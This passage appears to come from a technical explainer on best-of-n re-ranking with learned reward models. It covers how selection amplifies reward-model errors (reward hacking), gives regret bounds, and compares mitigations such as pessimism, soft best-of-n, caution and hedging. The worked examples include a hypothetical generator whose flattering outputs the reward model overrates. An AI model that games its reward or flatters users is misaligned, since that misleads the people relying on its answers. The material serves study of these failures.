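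The 68% and 58% results involve different amounts of computation at the time of use, because best-of-64 makes 64 attempts and the PPO-trained generator makes one. Nakano and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the difference, along with three others. Searching the web is unpredictable, so it helps to visit many sites and judge afterwards what they contained. The reward model had learned mainly from answers by imitation-trained generators, with and without re-ranking, so it may have been more reliable on such answers than on those of a PPO-trained generator. PPO also has many settings to tune. They had also found that careful tuning of the imitation-trained generator removed much of the advantage PPO had first seemed to have over it.

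The paper gives two possible reasons why combining PPO with re-ranking added so little. Both methods optimise against the same reward model, which is easy to over-optimise, and PPO makes the generator's outputs less varied, so re-ranking has less to choose from. The paper does not test these reasons separately. PPO did help when the system generated only one answer per question. For a fixed amount of inference computation, a moderate amount of re-ranking was most efficient, with 4 answers per question for the 760-million-parameter model, 16 for the 13-billion model and 64 for the 175-billion model.

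### The same scorer again, or a different one

The $n$-times bound is relative to the generator that supplies the candidates. If reward training has already made a fault common, re-ranking with the same reward model starts from that higher rate and selects for the same error again. In the three-output example, the generator trained with a KL penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$ produces C 40% of the time. The table shows the result when a developer then draws four outputs from it.

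| Selection from the trained generator | Share of C | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (one draw) | 40% | 0.55 |
| Best-of-4 with the same reward model | 87% | 0.20 |
| The same, after a veto that catches 90% of C outputs | 15% | 0.77 |
| Best-of-4 with a scorer that ranks all three outputs correctly | 3% | 0.87 |

The veto is a second model that can only reject candidates, and the developer draws again if it rejects all four. It doesn't have to rank good answers, so it may be easier to build than a second full scorer. To be selected, a faulty output must be drawn and then missed by the veto. If the veto misses a share $m$ of faulty outputs, independently of how the reward model scores them, the $n$-times bound for a single batch falls from $nq$ to $nqm$. This reduction depends on the independence, because a veto that makes the same errors as the reward model would miss the faulty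 outputs that score highest.

Experiments with language models that check answers support using a dissimilar scorer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were biased towards accepting wrong solutions when they checked their own work or that of a model from the same family. It compared 24 same-family pairs with 108 cross-family pairs. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more often the checker accepted wrong ones. These checkers accept or reject an answer, so the result applies directly to vetoes. *Selecting or Solving?* likewise recommends a checker that is from another family and clearly stronger than the generator.

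A reward model trained on different data or a different underlying model can still help choose among outputs. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used reward models trained on various datasets and underlying models to choose among 16 solutions from an imitation-trained Qwen model. All 18 combinations beat random choice, some by more than 12 percentage points. But random choice is a low baseline, and the generator had not been trained against any of the reward models. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to train a generator against one reward model and then compare re-ranking by that model with re-ranking by another.

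### Why more draws eventually hurt

Even with an untouched generator, a larger $n$ gives the reward model more chances to pick an output that it overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the loss depends on $n$. They compare best-of-n with some better generator $\pi_g$ that the developer would like to match, and they call the shortfall in mean true reward the regret. It depends on two quantities:

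$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_g}\!\left[\frac{\pi_g(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right], \qquad \varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y))^2\big].$$

The coverage coefficient $\kappa$ measures how rarely the reference generator produces what $\pi_g$ would. If $\pi_g$ always gives one particular answer, and $\pi_0$ gives that answer 10% of the time, then $\kappa = 10$. The reward-model error $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error on the reference generator's ordinary outputs. With rewards between 0 and $R$, and $n$ at least a constant times $\kappa\log(R/\varepsilon)$, they prove that

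$$\text{regret}\ \lesssim\ R\,\frac{\kappa\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}\ +\ \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor.

The $\kappa/n$ term falls as $n$ grows because, with enough draws, someone who knew $\pi_g$ could choose among them almost as if sampling from $\pi_g$. Best-of-n chooses from the same draws, and its choice always has at least as high a predicted reward as that person's. The remaining question is how far that predicted reward can be from the true reward.

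The rising term $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$ follows from the $n$-times bound. Selection makes no output more than $n$ times as probable, and squared error is never negative, so the average squared error among selected outputs is at most $n$ times its ordinary value, $\varepsilon^2$. The average size of the error is therefore at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary outputs can be much less accurate on selected ones, but its root-mean-square error grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt{n}$.

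The best $n$ balances the two terms. If we drop the constant and the logarithm and set $R = 1$, the bound becomes $\kappa/n + \varepsilon\sqrt n$, which is smallest at $n = (2\kappa/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. For $\kappa = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 159 draws.

| n | Falling term | Rising term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
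| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ were one eighth as large, the best $n$ would be four times as large and the regret at that $n$ would fall to a quarter. In general, the regret at the best $n$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, more slowly than the error itself.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a better analysis could not remove the problem. For every $n$, there are cases with good coverage in which best-of-n loses about $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. Whatever $n$ the developer chooses, there are also cases in which the regret is at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The lowest regret any method can guarantee is proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon^2}$, and the improved selection rules in the next section can achieve it.

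One of their constructions has three outputs, much like A, B and C. The misleading output has a base probability of $1/(2n)$, and the reward model overrates it by $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. For $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the base probability is 0.5% and the error is 0.5. The output is so rare that this large error uses up only half of the permitted average squared error. Yet 100 draws include the misleading output 39% of the time, and best-of-n then returns it. A test on ordinary outputs could easily miss the error.

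Best-of-n does better on questions with right and wrong answers. The natural target for these questions picks only correct answers, each in proportion to its base probability, so no output needs to become more than $\kappa$ times as common. Huang and colleagues prove that in this case, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is close to the best that any method can guarantee.

In these experiments, four generators answered GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 8,192 sampled answers per question. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single sampled answer. OASST is the smallest of the four reward models and ArmoRM is the largest.

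| Generator | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3% | +1% | +6% | +6% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4% | +11% | +27% | +30% |
| Mistral-7B | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |

With the OASST reward model, accuracy rose for small $n$ and then fell until it was worse than with no selection. With the two strongest reward models, the gains were still large at 8,192 draws. A safe value of $n$ therefore depends on the reward model and, according to the theory, also on the prompt. A developer does not know $\kappa$ or $\varepsilon$ for a new prompt, so finding the best $n$ requires some measure of true quality.

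### A different verdict when the measure is win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, even when answers are not simply right or wrong. This does not contradict the earlier result, because they use a different measure of success and a different assumption about the reward model.

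They measure performance by the win rate, the probability that the selected output is truly better than a random output from $\pi_0$, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, roughly the probability that it ranks two random outputs from $\pi_0$ in the wrong order. This pairwise error matches how developers train and test reward models and, like best-of-n, depends only on the order of the scores. If the reward model in the three-output example gave C a score of 15 instead of 1.5, $\varepsilon^2$ would rise from 0.04 to 4.4, but the pairwise error would stay at 4%.

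They bound the shortfall in win rate against $\pi_g$ by

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}\ +\ \mathcal{E}_M, \qquad \mathcal{E}_M=\sum_y \max\{\pi_g(y|x)-M\,\pi_0(y|x),\,0\}, \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})},$$

again up to a constant. The part with $n\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ comes from the $n$-times bound, since selection can make a wrong ranking at most $n$ times as likely. The quantity $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the part of $\pi_g$'s probability that lies beyond $M$ times the reference generator's, and so out of reach. They then show that every selection method faces cases with nearly the same loss.

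The earlier paper's constructions make best-of-n look poor by using rare outputs with very high true reward, which hardly affect the win rate. Suppose that 99% of outputs have true rewards between 0 and 0.2, and 1% have a reward of 1. Returning the best ordinary output instead of an exceptional one loses 0.8 in true reward. But the ordinary output still beats 99% of random outputs, compared with a win rate of 99.5% for the exceptional one.

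Whether selection is better than a single draw can depend on which of the two measures is used. In the three-output example, best-of-16 lowers mean true reward from 0.74 to 0.68 because it returns the very bad output C more than a quarter of the time, but its win rate against a single draw is 55%. Someone choosing between two drafts of an email might reasonably care about the win rate. Mean true reward is the better measure for medical advice, where one terrible answer can outweigh several slight improvements. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in mean true reward.

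This result still depends on choosing the right $n$. In the example, the win rate falls to 21% at $n = 64$, and the bound also grows with $n$. Only a reward model that ranks every output correctly removes the danger of choosing too large an $n$. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a model is the best possible scorer for best-of-n at every $n$, but that it can do worse than a less accurate model in reinforcement learning. Gradient training depends on the differences between scores as well as their order, so a generator learns little from correctly ordered scores that are nearly equal.

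### Training the selection into the generator

Best-of-n multiplies the compute needed for every answer, so developers often train the generator to produce the selected outputs directly. In the simplest version, known as rejection sampling, they generate several outputs per prompt, keep those that score highest, and train the generator to imitate them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) cites the use of this technique in Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.

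Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, instead train the generator to match the whole best-of-n distribution. By the rank formula from the first section, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output with rank $u$ by

$$n\,u^{n-1} = n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}.$$

This has the same form as the penalised optimum in the first section, with $\log u$ as the reward and $\lambda = 1/(n-1)$. The developer can therefore estimate each output's rank from a few extra draws and then use ordinary reward training. An output with a huge score earns no more than any other top-ranked output, while the lowest-ranked outputs receive a heavy penalty. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method more robust to reward hacking. Their algorithm also trains the generator to imitate the selected outputs.

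A developer can also repeat the process of training towards the best of $n$ outputs. The best of $n$ outputs, each the best of $n$ draws, is the best of $n^2$ draws. Training towards best-of-2 ten times therefore approximates best-of-1,024, although no step needs more than a few outputs per prompt. On a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters, this gave more predicted reward at a given KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning at four penalty strengths. Google used the method for its Gemma 1.1 models. But predicted reward cannot reveal over-optimisation, and repetition avoids the computation that would normally discourage a developer from using a very large $n$. Twenty rounds would in theory reach best-of-1,048,576, which can raise a one-in-a-million fault to 65% of answers.

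Even after one round, the $n$-times bound no longer strictly holds, because the generator only approximates the best-of-n distribution. It can be within 0.006 nats of that distribution and still produce a fault once in every 1,000 answers that the distribution would produce once in a million. The developer also can no longer lower $n$ immediately, and has no rejected candidates to inspect when the generator is in use. The reward model's errors are now in the generator's parameters, where they can affect answers to other prompts.

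Another option is to keep using best-of-n and train the generator to work well with it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a version that trains the generator so that expert answers are more likely to be selected by best-of-n, rather than more likely in a single draw. The developer can still change $n$ and read the rejected candidates, but the $n$-times bound now applies to the retrained generator, whose faults may be more common than the original's.

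## Selection rules that distrust extreme scores

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, so drawing more outputs also means selecting more aggressively. Several newer rules control the two separately. Others correct the scores or use some true rewards to find the best n.

### Weights that grow in a straight line

Huang and colleagues, whose regret bound for best-of-n eventually rises with n, designed a rule called InferenceTimePessimism. It doesn't return the highest-scoring output but samples from

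$$\pi(y|x) = \pi_0(y|x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\tau}{\eta}\right\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the strength of a penalty, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Selection multiplies each output's probability by a weight $w = \pi/\pi_0$. This weight is zero for outputs whose predicted reward is below $\tau$, as with the Rényi divergence earlier. Above $\tau$, each extra point of predicted reward adds $1/\eta$ to the weight.

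The straight line comes from the choice of penalty. The rule maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(w-1)^2\big],$$

where the second term is a multiple of the χ² divergence. Raising an output's weight slightly gains $\hat r$ and costs $\eta(w-1)$, per unit of its reference probability. At the optimum, gain minus cost is the same for every output that the rule can return, so $w$ is a linear function of $\hat r$. Under a KL penalty the cost is $\lambda(\log w+1)$. It rises so slowly with $w$ that $\log w$ is linear in the score, and $w$ grows exponentially.

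The χ² penalty also limits the damage from the reward model's errors. Let $e$ be the error on an output and $\varepsilon^2$ its mean square under $\pi_0$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average error after selection:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,|e|] \le \sqrt{\kappa_\pi}\,\varepsilon \le \frac{\eta}{2}\kappa_\pi + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\eta}, \qquad \kappa_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2].$$

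The penalty equals $\frac{\eta}{2}(\kappa_\pi-1)$, so the rule maximises predicted reward minus $\frac{\eta}{2}\kappa_\pi$, apart from a constant. Its true reward is therefore at most $\varepsilon^2/2\eta$ below that maximum. The better generator $\pi_g$ from the previous section, with coverage coefficient $\kappa$, is one of the candidates for the maximum, and its predicted reward is at most $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\varepsilon$ below its true reward. Together these facts give

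$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\kappa}\,\varepsilon + \frac{\eta\kappa}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\eta}.$$

Setting $\eta = \varepsilon/\sqrt\kappa$ gives a bound of $2\sqrt\kappa\,\varepsilon$, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. With $\kappa = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 0.06. The corresponding figure for best-of-n at its best n was 0.19, although that calculation left out a constant and a logarithm.

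To apply the rule, the developer draws $n$ outputs, scores them, and sorts them to find the $\tau$ at which their average weight is 1. The developer then goes through outputs one by one, accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and returns the first one accepted. If scores lie between 0 and $R$, this takes about $R/\eta$ draws, up to a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL solution this way can take about $e^{R/\lambda}$ draws. Once $n$ is large enough for a given $\eta$, the guarantee holds for any larger $n$.

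In the three-output example from the first section, the result depends heavily on $\eta$. With many draws and $\eta = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.565, and the rule returns A 82% of the time, B 9% and the faulty output C 9%. Mean true reward is 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a single draw. At $\eta = 0.01$ the threshold rises to 1.0, above A's score, so the rule always returns C and true reward is 0.1. Taking "always A" as the better generator, the theory recommends $\eta = 0.14$, which gives a mean true reward of 0.80, but a developer can't calculate this value without knowing $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$, which are unknown in practice. The straight line also fails to protect against a large enough error. At $\eta = 0.2$, any score for C above 10.9 makes the rule return only C.

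Huang and colleagues also tried the rule in the GSM8K experiment from the previous section. The table compares its relative changes in accuracy with those of best-of-8,192 for the smallest and the largest reward model.

| Generator | OASST: best-of-n | OASST: pessimism | ArmoRM: best-of-n | ArmoRM: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
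| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The rule prevented the losses from the weak reward model but reduced the gain from the strong one. The comparison favours the rule, because the researchers used the best $\eta$ they found but did not tune n. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n did about as well as the rule. Their theory predicts this for answers that are either right or wrong, so these benchmarks cannot show the advantage the rule should have on graded answers.

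### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n also chooses at random among the candidates, but with exponential weights. It draws $n$ outputs and returns output $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\hat r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\hat r_j/\lambda}}.$$

A very small $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives a random draw. As $n$ grows, the distribution approaches the KL-penalised optimum from the first section without training. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) and analyses what happens when the reward model is wrong.

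For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that the divergence from $\pi_0$ is at most

$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-1/\lambda}}.$$

This stays below $1/\lambda$ nats however large $n$ becomes. Their regret bound for best-of-n contains the reward model's largest error on any output. The bound for soft best-of-n instead contains an exponentially weighted average of the errors, which is smaller, but it adds a term proportional to $\lambda$ because the rule sometimes doesn't pick the best candidate. Some softening therefore gives a better bound if the reward model's worst errors are much larger than its typical ones. If the reward model is perfect, best-of-n has the better bound.

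The experiment used a small Olmo 2 generator, prompts from a dataset of safety vulnerabilities, up to 256 draws, and a language model to judge harmlessness. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. The effect was small, since the scores ranged only from roughly 0.48 to 0.52, compared with about 0.50 to 0.85 for a strong reward model.

A cap on KL divergence gives little protection in the three-output example. With many draws, soft best-of-n's mean true reward stays at or below 0.745 for every $\lambda$, because C's weight grows too fast. InferenceTimePessimism reaches 0.81 at its best setting, and ordinary best-of-4 reaches 0.82.

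### A random pick from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block, who proved that a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate, also propose a version that is safe at large $n$. It draws $n$ outputs, ranks them by predicted reward, and picks one at random from the top $n/M$, rounded up. With $M = 4$ and 1,000 draws, it picks from the 250 highest-ranked outputs. When $n$ is no larger than $M$, only the top-ranked output is eligible, so the rule is the same as best-of-n.

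The rule keeps the bound from the previous section with $M$ in place of $n$. Any one draw has a chance of at most $M/n$ of being picked, and $n$ draws contain an output $y$ on average $n\,\pi_0(y|x)$ times. No output can therefore become more than $M$ times as common, even with a million draws. The shortfall in win rate against $\pi_g$ is at most a constant times

$$\mathcal{E}_M + M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac{1}{n},$$

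where $\mathcal{E}_M$ and the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ are the quantities from the previous section. Extra draws only shrink the last term.

This version of the bound is for win rate against the reference generator, but benchmarks often use another system as the opponent. In that case, the first two terms are multiplied by $L$, the largest ratio of that system's probability for an output to the reference generator's, and the last term becomes $\sqrt{M/n}$. At $M = 4$, the original last term falls to 0.01 after 100 draws, while the new one takes 40,000 draws to fall that far.

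In the three-output example with many draws, the top quarter contains every C, and the rest of it is A. The rule with $M = 4$ therefore returns C 8% of the time, for a mean true reward of 0.84, slightly better than best-of-4. But from $M = 50$ upwards, the top fraction is entirely C. The developer still has to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block offer no experiments to guide the choice. They prove that InferenceTimePessimism can have a win-rate shortfall many times larger than their rule's, even when both use their best settings. They still expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where performance doesn't have to hold up as n grows.

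### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar outputs

Rules that limit the weight of high-scoring outputs do so whether the high score is deserved or mistaken. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that such rules are too conservative and also hold back good outputs that are slightly unusual. Their method instead corrects the scores, using a second network to estimate how unfamiliar each output is.

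The second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal state at one layer. Its training data are ordinary outputs of the generator, so it needs prompts but no human labels. On similar outputs the predictor should be accurate, and on unusual ones it should make larger errors. With $T(x,y)$ for the reward model's internal state and $P(x,y)$ for the prediction, the rule returns the candidate with the highest value of

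$$\hat r(x,y) - c\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2.$$

Reinforcement learning methods often use a similar prediction error as a bonus for exploring new situations, an approach known as curiosity. Yu and colleagues subtract the error instead and call their method caution.

Their theorem covers a simplified case in which each output is a vector drawn from a normal distribution and true reward is a linear function of a few of its directions. The reward model is also linear and is correct in those directions, but it gives weight to others that don't affect true reward. Under further assumptions about the two networks, the output chosen by caution beats best-of-n's choice by an amount that grows at least like $\sqrt{\log n}$. As $n$ grows, the gap between caution's choice and the best of the $n$ candidates becomes negligible relative to the best candidate's reward.

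If the credited and the wrongly credited parts of the score are independent and have equal spread, best-of-n achieves $1/\sqrt2$, or 71%, of the best candidate's true reward on average. That share doesn't depend on $n$, so best-of-n also keeps improving as $n$ grows. The theorem shows that caution gains more than best-of-n, and it can hold even when best-of-n doesn't get worse.

In the experiments, best-of-n became less accurate when n grew too large. A Llama 3.2 generator with 3 billion parameters answered questions from three benchmarks, with OASST as the reward model and up to 512 draws per question. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

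| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both (caution) | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

In Yu and colleagues' results, accuracy on GSM8K falls by 1.5 points from its peak, although they describe it as rising throughout. Caution removes most of this decline. On the two harder benchmarks, a rule that ignored the predicted reward did best, so much of the benefit comes from preferring typical answers to those OASST scores highly.

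One GSM8K example suggests what the predictor responds to. A long answer to a problem about three people's laundry halved the wrong number and omitted the required format for the final answer. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000 candidates, and re-ranking with caution moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the missing format made the answer look unfamiliar. If so, the rule demoted it for its format rather than for the math mistake.

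The main setting is the share of weight given to the familiarity term. On GSM8K, accuracy with 512 draws stayed at about 80% or 81% for any share from 0.6 to 1. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's internal states more accurately but selected worse answers, presumably because they also predicted unfamiliar outputs well. When the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy with 512 draws never exceeded 74.9%.

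### Finding the peak

Auctions have a related problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to re-ranking and recommends hedging, which means selecting only as strongly as the reward model's accuracy justifies. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the selection strength that maximizes true reward.

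It first replaces each predicted reward by its rank $u$ between 0 and 1. If $r(u)$ is the true reward at rank $u$, best-of-n has a mean true reward of $\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$. Treating $n$ as continuous and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for a peak:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor $1+n\log u$ is positive for ranks $u$ above $e^{-1/n}$, which is 0.94 at $n = 16$. Raising $n$ from 16 shifts probability from outputs below the 94th percentile to outputs above it, which helps only if the outputs above are better on average. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that true reward and rank have zero covariance among the selected outputs.

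HedgeTune needs a sample of outputs with both predicted and true scores. A developer can obtain the true scores once, from people or from a judge too expensive for routine use, and then keep the resulting setting. But the sample must include enough outputs with the high predicted scores that lead to selection. Best-of-64 typically returns outputs from about the top 1.5% by predicted reward, and a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about 15 of those.

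Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the curve of true reward either only rises, only falls or has a single turning point. This does not hold for all such rewards. Suppose that, with responses ranked by learned reward, true reward is 0.8 in the lower half, 0.1 from there to the 90th percentile, 1 up to the 99th and 0 in the top 1%. Best-of-n then has a mean true reward of 0.53 at $n = 1$, 0.40 at 3, 0.71 at 25 and 0.37 at 100, so the curve turns twice. A single peak is guaranteed if true reward rises and then falls as the rank increases. Otherwise, a search for a zero derivative could stop at the low point, so a developer with true scores should calculate the whole curve.

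In a controlled test, the researchers took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the reward model exact except on the top few per cent of its scores, where higher scores meant lower quality. With the top 5% affected, soft best-of-n at its best setting earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from roughly 50 draws onwards. They also repeated the gold-model design of Coste and colleagues, with and without reversed labels. Hedging recovered the peak gold-model score where over-optimisation occurred, but when the reward model disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was to pick a response at random. The gold model had scored 12,600 responses to each prompt, far more than people could label.

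The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of draws to 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$. Averaging the best-of-n density over this variable gives $(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$, which is nearly exponential in the rank $u$. At equal expected rank, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the KL-penalised optimum for ranks. Yu and colleagues consider the improvement from such KL-based rules limited, because the divergence of best-of-n already grows only with $\log n$.

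### Rare faults and common ones

InferenceTimePessimism, soft best-of-n and the top-fraction rule need hardly any computation beyond drawing and scoring the candidates. Caution requires training an additional network, and its developers estimate that scoring with it takes computation of the same order as scoring with the reward model. Hedging adds no computation per answer and may reduce the number of draws, but it first requires collecting true scores.

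The difference is larger when the reward model is confidently wrong about common outputs. Suppose 40% of a generator's outputs to a prompt flatter the user and have a predicted reward of 1.0 but a true reward of 0.2. The rest have a predicted and true reward of 0.7. The table compares this case with the three-output example, in which the fault is rare. The rows for InferenceTimePessimism, soft best-of-n and the top-fraction rule apply when there are many draws, and the row for caution applies when C is unfamiliar enough to the predictor to rank below A.

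| Rule | Rare fault: share of C | Rare fault: mean true reward | Common fault: share of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 2% | 0.74 | 40% |
| Best-of-4 | 8% | 0.82 | 87% |
| Best-of-64 | 73% | 0.32 | 100% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, η = 0.2 | 9% | 0.80 | 76% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.2 | 40% | 0.55 | 75% |
| Top-fraction rule, M = 4 | 8% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Caution with 64 draws | 0% | 0.90 | 100% |
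| Hedged best-of-n | 8% (n = 4) | 0.82 | 40% (n = 1) |

Caution does best against the rare fault but gives no protection against flattery, the common one, because flattery is familiar to the predictor. An ensemble would have the same weakness if all its members had learned to score flattery highly. Hedging changes only how strongly the reward model selects. It is the only rule that avoids making matters worse, since any selection lowers the true score, but it can't reduce flattery below 40%.

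The guarantees for the other rules aren't useful here because they depend on the reward model being accurate on the reference generator's ordinary outputs, and it ranks 48% of random pairs wrongly. But an error this common is easy to find. If people rated 20 ordinary outputs to the prompt, about eight would be flattering, with a high predicted reward and a low rating.
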